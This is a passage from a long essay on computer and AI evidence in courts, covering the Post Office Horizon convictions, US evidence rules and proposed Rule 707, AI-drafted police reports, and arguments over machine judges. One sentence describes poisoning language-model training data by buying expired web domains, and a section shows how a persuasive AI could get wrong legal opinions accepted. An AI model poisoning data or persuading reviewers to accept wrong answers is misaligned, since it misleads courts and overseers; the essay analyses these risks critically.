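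The old rule had caused some pointless arguments. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), drivers challenged the results of a breath-testing machine because its clock was wrong by more than an hour. The House of Lords held that this did not make the alcohol reading inadmissible. But the barrister Paul Marshall, cited in Solicitors Journal, argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. Horizon had bugs that subpostmasters could not see and had not caused.

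The presumption that a computer was working is usually correct, but it can be much less reliable in court because prosecutors choose only the accounts that show money missing. This is the same base-rate problem as with the traffic robots' warnings. Suppose the software shows a false shortfall in one account in 1,000, and a subpostmaster steals from another one in 1,000. The software is right about 99.9% of accounts, but half of the shortfalls it shows are false, so a shortfall in a case that reaches court is as likely to be a software error as a theft.

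A subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but the Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon and did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. She had blamed Horizon, but she could not identify a bug, and the law did not require the Post Office to show that there was none.

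Section 69 might not have saved her. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills because she was familiar with how they worked. A Post Office manager could have given similar evidence about Horizon in good faith. A rule that puts the burden on the prosecution helps only if courts demand stronger evidence, such as the system's list of known faults.

In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the British government blamed the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court. This is true of outright lies, but the Post Office also benefited from saying nothing, and it would have lost the case by staying silent under the opposite rule.

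Alan Bates and other subpostmasters sued, and in 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had been unreliable. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. Individual appeals were so slow that Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions all at once. Solicitors Journal calls the Act unprecedented.

### What became of the review

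The Ministry of Justice consulted on the presumption from January to April 2025. In September 2026 it was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", and the presumption seems to remain the law. One peer called the consultation "a backward step" because a workable reform was already before Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. After the House of Lords debated another amendment in February 2026, a minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

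Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the review, wants prosecutors and software developers to have to show that a system is reliable. The main objection is cost, since phones and computers supply evidence in a large share of trials. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, expects in *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025) that courts would soon settle what proof they need and that the burden would then shrink.

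The ministry suggests limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and leaving out what a device merely captures, such as photographs and text messages. In the invented cyclist's case, the presumption would still cover the video of the junction but not the face match. That distinction seems sensible, but the ministry also counts breathalyser readings as captured, even though a breathalyser calculates its result and the calculation can be wrong. Outside experts who examined the code of the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine that New Jersey's police used, found it generally sound but with a programming error. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court ordered the maker to fix the error.

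### How a machine's output gets into an American trial

American federal courts have no general presumption like the English one. A prosecutor who offered the face match would have to satisfy several separate rules, none of which was written with such a machine in mind.

A prosecutor must first authenticate a machine's record. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, she needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what she claims it is. One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system that produced the record and show that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify this in writing, so often no witness has to come to court.

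These rules confuse whether a record is authentic with whether it is reliable. A certificate can establish that the printout came from the police's face matcher, but the matcher may still be bad at recognising faces. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that the words "accurate result" wrongly combine authenticity with reliability. Under the official note on Rule 902(13), the opponent can still object that a certified result is unreliable, but she must have some basis for the objection.

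The rule against hearsay rarely helps a person challenging a machine's record. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof that it is true, and under the federal rules only a person can make a "statement". In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), border agents had arrested a man who said he was still in Mexico, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a pin at the place of arrest. The appeal court reasoned that the pin would be hearsay if an agent had placed and labelled it by hand, but not if the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates.

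In Britain, Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, takes the opposite view. He told the House of Lords that evidence derived from a computer is hearsay (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives a practical reason against treating such evidence as hearsay, which is that the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

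The Constitution also gives a criminal defendant the right to confront "the witnesses against him". In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not prove a driver's blood alcohol level with one analyst's signed report and have a different analyst testify about it. But Justice Sotomayor noted that the prosecutors had not relied on a machine's raw data alone, and lower courts have usually held that such data have no human "witness" for the defendant to confront. Under those rulings, a defendant has the right to question fewer people as a laboratory automates more of its work.

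Expert evidence faces a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party offering the evidence must show that, more likely than not, the expert used sufficient data and reliable methods and applied those methods reliably. If an expert relies on the face matcher, the court can examine the matcher too. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when the result is presented by an officer who only ran the matcher.

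### Testing a machine as a court tests a witness

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, tried to fill this gap in *Machine Testimony* (2017). Courts distrust hearsay because the absent speaker may have lied, spoken ambiguously, or seen or remembered events wrongly. Roth argues that a machine's output has similar dangers. A manufacturer can design software to mislead, a score can be ambiguous, and bad data or a wrong assumption can produce an error. She concludes that when a jury must take a machine's claim on trust, the machine's credibility is at issue just as a witness's would be.

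She doesn't apply this to all electronic evidence. When a phone displays a threatening text message, the sender's credibility matters, because the phone only passes on what a human wrote. But when a program concludes that two faces belong to the same person, the claim comes from the program itself.

Roth looks for safeguards that would do for machines what an oath and cross-examination do for human witnesses. Developers could validate the software before anyone uses it. The defence could get access to the program before trial, see its earlier results, question the people who designed it, and tell the jury about any inconsistent outputs. The cyclist's lawyer, for example, might photograph 100 volunteers at the same junction after dark and count how many the matcher misidentifies. For some machines, lawmakers could require other evidence before a conviction.

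A New York murder case in 2016 showed the value of comparing one machine with another. Two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed DNA from under the victim's fingernails. STRmix linked it to the accused, while TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. The judge excluded the STRmix result and later acquitted the accused. If the prosecution had used only STRmix and nobody had checked the result, the court would have heard a precise number without learning that another program found the same evidence inconclusive.

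Testing a program shows how often it goes wrong but, unlike cross-examining a witness, doesn't show what went wrong on a particular evening. For that, an examiner needs the log and, ideally, a copy of the software on which to run the case again. Tests also cost far more than a fine for crossing on red, but thousands of defendants can rely on the same test, as New Jersey's drivers could with the Alcotest.

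### The attempt to write Rule 707

In May 2025 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence voted 8–1 to publish a proposed Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. Its purpose was to stop parties from avoiding the test for experts by not calling one. It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

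After more than 70 written comments and two hearings, the committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. It requires notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

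Furman's draft note to the revised rule would have judges consider many of the questions that someone examining the cyclist's conviction would ask. They would consider whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether anyone had validated the system in similar conditions. They would also ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opposing party and independent researchers can access the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude that result unless the party offering it can show, through an expert and validation studies, that the system is rarely wrong.

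Critics question whether such a rule is needed. The American Bar Association considers it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). One witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that he had found no case in which anyone had offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence without experts is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because face matchers are not generative AI and a guilty plea leaves no judicial opinion to find.

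Defining "machine-generated" has proved even harder. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, complained that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. Limiting the rule to AI meets that complaint, but the rule would then probably not apply to Horizon, the ordinary accounting software behind Britain's best-known computer injustice. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports Roth's suggested wording, "computer-generated conclusions", which looks better because it depends on the content of the output and not on how the system's makers built it.

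Some lawyers feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". Another worry remains even if a judge examines the evidence carefully before trial. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* asks how anyone can test the evidence in front of a jury without an expert to cross-examine. Furman's note suggests warning jurors not to assume that a result is reliable because a machine produced it, but a warning is a rather weak substitute for cross-examination.

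Proposed Rule 707 may never become law. At the committee's expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026, speakers struggled to separate AI from ordinary software and the committee appeared split, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to an estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

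### When the machine on trial is the main witness

Suppose the street machine and the cyclist collide, and she breaks her wrist. She says it rolled into her. Its log shows that it was standing still and she rode into it. There is no other witness, and the police own the machine and hold the log. They are in the same position as the Post Office, except that the machine's own conduct is in dispute.

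The simplest way for courts and legislators to weaken the operator's control over the evidence is to give someone else a copy. Depositing a hash with an outsider exposes later changes to the log, but it doesn't stop the police from losing the log or refusing to hand it over. Sending the data to a court or an independent inspector within minutes of any collision would prevent both. Sending data from every minute of every patrol would be expensive, but sending only the data from collisions, arrests and uses of force would cost little.

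The cyclist also needs the machine's error history. A log showing that the machine stood still is less convincing if the machine's wheel sensor has failed 12 times that year. Many subpostmasters recalled that Post Office staff had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and a single defendant could hardly find out otherwise. A list of complaints from other branches would have helped them more than a perfect log of their own accounts.

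Such a list is useful only if it reaches the defence. The British government announced in July 2026 that it would legislate to let police use AI to review and summarise material from investigations, some of which run to millions of files (Home Office, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*). Officers now do this by hand and certainly miss things. But if the software overlooked a report about a faulty sensor, the defence might never learn that it existed. The police should at least record what they told the software to look for and check samples of what it set aside.

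American courts have sometimes given defence experts access to the machine itself. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered that the defence could examine TrueAllele's source code under conditions that protected the maker's trade secrets. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the same court ruled that a man whom police had found through facial recognition was entitled to information about the search, including the system's error rates. These rulings bind only New Jersey courts, but they are good evidence that secrecy need not prevent proper testing.

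#### What should follow when the record is missing

If the police have lost the log, a court could infer that it would have helped the cyclist. American law currently makes this difficult. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the loss of evidence that might have helped a defendant does not violate the Constitution unless the police acted in bad faith. In federal civil cases, a jury may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive the other side of them. Someone who never had access to the system will find it very hard to prove what its owner intended.

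The long dispute over Capture, the software that some post offices used before Horizon, shows how uncertainty can protect an operator. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office opposed appeals in 2026 partly because it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture evidence. The independent commission that reviews possible miscarriages of justice had concluded there was a clear case that the convictions were unsafe. The Post Office may be right that other evidence supports some of them, which is for the Court of Appeal to decide. But an organisation should not benefit from doubts about what its own prosecutions were based on.

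A fairer rule would base the inference from a missing record on a duty to keep it, not on bad intentions. If the law required the police to save the log of every collision and they failed to, the court would presume that the machine had been moving unless they proved otherwise. The rule would need limits, because an operator who overwrote routine video before anyone complained has done little wrong, and the loss of one temperature reading should not decide a case about a broken wrist.

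### Reports that software drafts and an officer signs

American police already use a machine to write part of the record. Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, launched Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer fills in gaps, edits the text and signs it. This is decision support, and the finished report can influence whether a prosecutor brings charges, a judge grants bail or the accused pleads guilty.

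Draft One writes its drafts from the camera's audio and doesn't use the video. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at a man who is lying still, the draft may describe him as resisting. The officer should correct this error, but may not notice it or may prefer to leave it in. When the officer rereads the report before a trial a year later, he may come to mistake the machine's version for his own memory.

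In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, criticised Draft One, software that writes draft police reports, for not keeping its drafts. Once an officer had finished a report, nobody could compare it with what the software had written. If the report was wrong, the officer could blame the software, and neither the defence nor his own chief could check whether he was right. Keeping the drafts would have created more material for police to disclose, which is a reason to keep them. It would also protect an honest officer, since the draft could prove that he had corrected an error.

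California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires a police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that he has reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The police must keep the first draft as long as they keep the final report, along with an audit trail that identifies at least who used the AI and which video or audio it worked from.

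With the first draft, a lawyer can see whether the officer changed anything, and supervisors can look for officers who never do. SB 524 doesn't expressly require police to keep the transcript or identify the exact version of the model, so it may be impossible to find out whether an error came from the speech recognition or the language model. Under the law, a draft is not the officer's own statement. This is fair to an officer who rejected the machine's wording, but a lawyer who wants to use the changes against the officer will have to argue that the editing reveals something, rather than treat the draft as the officer's words.

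The same question about drafts arises when experts use AI. An expert might ask a chatbot to analyse sensor data or to find arguments for the conclusion his client wants, and only the prompts would show which. Federal civil procedure gives grounds for both disclosing and withholding the prompts, because experts must disclose the facts and data they considered, but drafts of their reports are protected. According to Baker Botts, only a handful of courts have decided how much of an expert's prompts and AI work can enter the record. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that a committee in Ontario has proposed requiring parties who offer AI-generated evidence to disclose the system, the training methods and the prompts.

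Requiring experts to disclose their prompts seems the better rule wherever the AI's answer affected their conclusions. A chatbot can't come to court and explain what the expert asked for, as a human assistant could. A court could let experts withhold prompts they used only to correct grammar, since those are much less important.

### What video can settle

If the street machine kept its video, some disputes would be easy to resolve. A clear recording can establish that the light was red, the rider wore a green coat, and the machine rolled forward before the collision. If it also showed that the rider was taller than the cyclist, a face score of 71 would hardly matter.

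People still interpret the same recording differently. *Scott v. Harris* (2007) concerned a police officer who ended a chase by ramming a speeding driver's car, which left the driver paralysed. The Supreme Court watched a video of the chase and held that no reasonable jury could believe the driver's claim that he had posed little danger. For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the court, but agreement varied with people's race, income and politics. The video showed how the cars had moved, but viewers still had to judge how much danger justified the ramming.

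The camera's position matters too. Broderick Turner, Eugene Caruso and colleagues, in *Body Camera Footage Leads to Lower Judgments of Intent than Dash Camera Footage* (2019), showed people the same events from different viewpoints. Viewers judged an officer's actions to be less intentional in body camera footage than in dash camera footage, largely because a camera on his chest shows little of him. A robot's camera also shows little of the robot, so it may record the cyclist falling in detail without showing the wheel that hit her.

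Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse found in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016) that people watching video of a real shooting thought the gunman had acted more deliberately when they saw it in slow motion, partly because he seemed to have had more time to think. Telling them how much time had really passed reduced the effect but did not remove it. A court that needs slow motion to see whether a wheel moved should also watch the recording at normal speed before deciding what anyone intended.

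A recording can also miss what happened before it started or after it stopped. Many body cameras save the half-minute before an officer switches them on, but without sound, so an insult or a warning can be missing from an otherwise complete video. Even perfect video of a machine's surroundings does not show how the machine classified them. Footage from the Baltimore County school could show a boy with a bag of crisps, but a court would need the system's log to establish that it had labelled the bag a gun, and with what confidence.

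Faked video has been a minor problem in American courts so far. In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 had dealt with a claim that evidence was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. Specialists from OpenAI and Meta warned the Boston meeting that fakes are becoming harder to detect. The committee has a draft rule in reserve that would require a party alleging a deepfake to first produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to prove that the recording is more likely than not genuine, which is a higher standard than usual.

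The first step stops people from dismissing every inconvenient video as a fake. But it could be unfair to the cyclist if only the police have the recording, because any traces of editing would be in a file she cannot examine. She should get the original file before she has to show that anything is wrong with it.

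## Are there good reasons to insist on a human judge?

Good records would help the cyclist challenge a machine's verdict, but they do not settle whether a machine should be giving verdicts. Many arguments for human judges mix two claims that are better kept apart. One is that a human would decide cases better, which evidence can test and better software could make false. The other is that people are entitled to a human judge even if a machine would decide just as well.

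### Giving reasons and owning them

A court that convicts someone usually gives its reasons so that the person can check them and appeal. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court has the authority to bind people only if a human judge has written reasons for the particular case and can defend them. He argues that a statistical system cannot supply such reasons because its output rests on correlations.

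English juries convict people without giving reasons. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons, provided the accused can understand the verdict from the rest of the proceedings. So not every conviction needs reasons written by a human.

The reasons a human judge gives can also leave out what drove the decision. In an experiment reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a simulated appeal. The judges upheld an unsympathetic defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than a sympathetic defendant's, but their written reasons did not mention what the defendant was like.

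Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, counts the duty to give reasons as an advantage of human judges, but accepts that humans and machines can both be black boxes. She cites the view that the law demands reasons because nobody can see into a human decision-maker's head. If so, a machine might meet the same need in another way, since an examiner can rerun a case with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes.

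A human judge's responsibility for her reasons is harder to replace. A magistrate who writes that a match score of 71 is too weak to convict will have to explain herself if she convicts on a score of 70 the next week. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) explore one way to keep a person responsible for the reasons. Under this "simulated judgments" model, a language model helps write the opinion, and a human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. This works only if the judge could defend each step of the opinion as her own.

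### Mercy and discretion

A magistrate could convict a rider who crossed on red while taking a bleeding child to hospital but impose no punishment, even though the rule does not mention such a case. Crootof argues that human judges can notice when a rule fits a case badly, whereas AI is "brittle" and lacks the common sense to depart from its instructions.

Even simple laws leave room for judgement. Crootof gives the example of an experiment on New York speed limits in which 52 programmers each wrote software to issue tickets from one car's recorded speeds on an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

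Crootof wrote before today's language models, which can read a letter about a bleeding child and take it into account, so brittleness is a weaker objection than it was in 2019. Two experiments bear on whether a model would also respond to the letter as a good judge would.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, which was the opposite of the result for the judges. Law students who had decided the same appeal behaved much like the model. Instructions meant to make the model act more like a human judge had little success.

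*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with GPT-5, using a road accident case in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the case in an earlier experiment did so 52% of the time.

A Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggested that the first result showed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Fallibility seems more likely. The appeal turned on a point of law, and a man's likeability has no bearing on whether he is guilty. Mercy mostly belongs to sentencing, which neither experiment tested. Each also used variations of a single invented case, so a perfect score says little about how the model would handle a messy file. Posner himself doubts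 that language models will replace judges soon, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

A court could let a machine decide guilt and leave the sentence to a human. The human could then still show mercy in the bleeding child's case, but the machine would have to exercise any discretion that is part of deciding guilt, such as judging whether someone acted "reasonably".

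In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman distinguish "codified justice", which values standardisation, from "equitable justice", which values discretion and mercy. They predict that AI will make people care more about codified justice. Their longer-term fears are that people will not understand the machine's decisions, courts will favour whatever fits into data, the public will lose faith in human judges, and citizens will stop taking part in the legal system. Comparing verdicts in individual cases could not reveal these changes.

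### Being judged by someone who can be judged

In *Keep humans on the bench*, Kralik (2026), a retired Los Angeles judge, defends human judges partly because they can be held to account. He points out that judges work in public, that appeal courts can correct them and that a commission can discipline them. He says a litigant who suspects that a program is biased would struggle even to find the programmers.

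Much of this accountability does not require a human judge. An appeal court can overturn a machine's verdict too, and a legislature could name an official who must answer for the system. An argument that the judge in particular must be human has to be about the relationship between the judge and the defendant.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue for human judges on the ground that, in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A magistrate who fines a cyclist for crossing on red might be caught doing the same next month, and she knows what a conviction would mean to her, whereas software faces no comparable risk.

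Another possible reason to insist on a human judge is that people should be heard. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought trials are distinctive because the parties take part by offering proofs and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, adds that a hearing respects people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If a machine cannot respond to reasons, it cannot give the cyclist a hearing in this sense. A language model does change its answer when given a better argument, though philosophers disagree about whether this means it understands the argument.

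These arguments explain why someone might want a human judge, but not why she should have to accept one. If a machine convicted fewer innocent people than magistrates do, an innocent cyclist might well choose the machine, and she should be allowed to give up her claim to a human judge. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* discusses a similar trial, in which both sides consent and a human judge is available on appeal.

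### Law that changes through cases

Judges also make law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), an American appeal court had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept a crewman on board. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that an owner is careless if a precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the loss if one happens. If a crewman costs $100 a day and his absence creates a 1% chance of $20,000 in damage, the expected loss is $200, so the owner should have paid for him. Lawyers still use this formula, though no statute contained it.

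Crootof fears that machines would make such changes rarer, a danger she calls "technological–legal lock-in". A rule becomes harder to change once engineers have turned it into software, and the common law is already conservative. Kralik adds that disagreement among trial judges about a new problem helps the appeal courts find a good answer. If every court used the same program, there might be no such disagreement.

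The obvious reply is that elected legislators should change the law. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) imagines a country where humans write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also use it to check in advance whether a planned action is legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome such a system.

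His country would be more predictable than any existing one, but legislators cannot foresee everything. If a statute from 1990 forbids "cycles" on a path, someone has to decide whether that includes an electric scooter. A model will give an answer that seems neutral, and Coan and Surden (2025) warn that its users could easily overlook what lies behind it. They compare the appeal of such systems to an old dream of removing judges' subjectivity from the law. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject the claim that consulting language models makes legal interpretation objective. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that the models are not yet fit for judges' chambers.

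None of this requires a human judge in every case. Most fines for crossing on red raise no new legal question. But someone has to spot the case that does, and a machine that misses it will apply the old rule without flagging the new question. Having human judges decide appeals and a random share of ordinary trials would let the law keep developing.

### Who controls the judge

Machine judges, like machine police, would weaken a check on government, because a minister who wanted more convictions would no longer need many people to go along with him. Judicial independence exists to keep ministers from influencing verdicts, and it would offer little protection if the ministry or its supplier could alter the machine overnight.

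Courts already depend on private suppliers for decision support. Kralik reports that the Los Angeles court is paying $300,000 for Learned Hand, the drafting software in its pilot, and that the software combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An update by any of the three companies might change the drafts that judges read. Kralik has an interest in the subject because he is affiliated with a firm that provides human arbitrators, but his demand that litigants be able to examine such software is still reasonable.

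Outsiders might also interfere. In Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, a speaker described research by Google staff on planting false information in the data used to train language models. Someone could do this by buying expired web domains for as little as $60.

Human judges can also be interfered with. Gentile (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* that several governments have used judicial reforms to tighten their control over the courts. Software has one advantage here, because bribes and threats against family don't work on it. A court could own its program, freeze the version it had tested, and require a public vote of senior judges before any change.

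That would answer much of the objection, but it would worsen lock-in, because a program that no minister can quickly change is also slow to follow a new precedent. The argument from independence therefore rules out renting a judge from a vendor, but not machine judges in principle.

### Would a persuasive machine be a good judge?

Eugene Volokh, the law professor who commented on the Phillips case, thinks it does not matter how a judge reaches a decision as long as the opinions are good. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a competition in which a program and ten average human performers complete the same ten tasks, such as writing opinions, and ten experts assess the results without knowing who wrote what. If the program did at least as well as the average human, it would be good enough to replace one. Courts would start by letting it draft opinions, and make it a judge once human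 judges consistently adopted its drafts.

Volokh is right to compare the machine with an average judge rather than a perfect one. His use of persuasiveness to measure a good opinion is more questionable. Experts would evaluate opinions by how persuasive they found them, and the finished AI judge would write an opinion for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. Volokh reasons that experts who find an argument persuasive have concluded that its result is correct.

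In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems had beaten debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A machine with this skill might win Volokh's competition without being a better judge.

Suppose a human judge and a machine each write 100 opinions, 80 of them correct. The experts accept 90% of the human's correct opinions and 30% of the wrong ones. The machine writes so well that they accept 95% of its correct opinions and 90% of the wrong ones.

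| | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted opinions that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human judge | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| Machine | 76 | 18 | 19% |

The machine wins by 94 to 78, even though it is right no more often. Persuasion is a good test only as long as wrong opinions are harder to defend than right ones.

These percentages are invented, and the experiments did not have experienced judges check written opinions against the precedents. Such readers may be much harder to fool. The competition could test this by also asking the machine for its best opinion for the other side. If the experts accepted both, we would learn little from their approval about which result was correct.

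Persuasive writing may also lose its value once everyone can produce it. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts a kind of arms race in which judges use AI to make their opinions more compelling and the public grows more cynical to avoid being fooled.

Volokh limits the criterion to questions of law and how the law applies to the facts, and would test fact-finding differently. The cyclist's dispute is about a fact, whether she was the rider. Even a well-argued opinion that she was would be no use if she was at work at the time.

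### Inconsistent judges and cases that never end

There is an argument against human judges even if machines are not brilliant, because human rulings can vary with the judge and with events unrelated to the case. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that a Colombian seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had an 88% chance of getting it with one judge and a 5% chance with another. Crootof cites a study in which juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost.

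Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a general right to a human decision is hard to justify because human discretion has often worked badly. He suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In statistics, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of 1,000 people rated 90% likely to be the rider, about 900 are. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality.

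The broader meaning is necessary because a machine can be statistically calibrated and still be useless. If 2% of passers-by cross on red, a machine that gives each of them a 2% chance of guilt is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish those who crossed on red from those who didn't. The cyclist would also need a way to show that the system used in her case was badly calibrated, and a body independent of that system to hear her.

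Consistency can be dangerous because a faulty program can get every case of a certain kind wrong, while a harsh judge affects only the people who come before her. The program's mistakes may be easier to find and fix, if someone is looking for them.

People also complain that courts are slow. Crown Courts in England and Wales, which hear the more serious criminal cases, had nearly 80,000 open cases in autumn 2025. Without a machine to decide the case, someone with a small claim and no money for a lawyer may never get a judgment at all. Kralik proposes hiring more judges, at least 100 by his estimate. That is the better solution if governments will pay for it. Otherwise, letting a machine decide small claims seems better than leaving them undecided, provided both sides consent and can appeal to a human.

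### What would it mean for a judge to be accurate?

Everyone accepts that baseball's pitch-tracking system is more accurate than the human umpire it can replace. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, reports that umpires wrongly call about 8% of balls and strikes, while the system is precise to within fractions of an inch. Yet even in baseball, people disagree about what counts as a strike. A pitch that just clips the edge of the strike zone is arguably a strike under the written definition, but umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect.

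Many other legal disputes have no answer that anyone can look up. Good video might show whether the cyclist crossed on red, but it can't show whether a match score of 71 is enough to convict someone. A researcher who calls a machine 95% accurate on questions like the second has to say whose answers she counted as correct.

Real-world outcomes can sometimes be used to compare judges with algorithms. In a study of bail decisions that Hasday quotes, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing as many people as judges did. But the researchers had to estimate what the people whom judges jailed would have done if released. The method also assumes that bail decisions are only about preventing crime, when other factors may matter legally, such as whether a defendant supports a family.

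Hasday suggests testing instead whether a machine predicts appeal judges' decisions better than lower judges do. This test would work for many more kinds of case, though the machine would also learn the appeal judges' mistakes.

He also considers a machine that reproduces what a majority of qualified judges would decide. The reasoning comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority is more reliable than its members if each is right more than half the time and they err independently. If each judge is right with probability *p*, a majority of three is right with probability

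*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441, or about 78%. With nine judges it rises to 90%. Nine copies of one program that make the same mistakes would stay at 70%. The theorem therefore supports using a machine that captures the views of many independent people. But it assumes that the question has a right answer, and lawyers dispute whether the hardest cases have one.

### Do people think a machine judge is fair?

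Even an accurate machine might fail if people refused to respect its decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested what Americans think of machine judges in two large experiments. Participants read about John Smith, who lost in every scenario. In the first experiment, he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second used only the bail case.

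Versions of the story differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether people could understand how the decision came about. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows the average effect of each change.

| | First experiment, 2020 | Second experiment, 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
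| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Understandable decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

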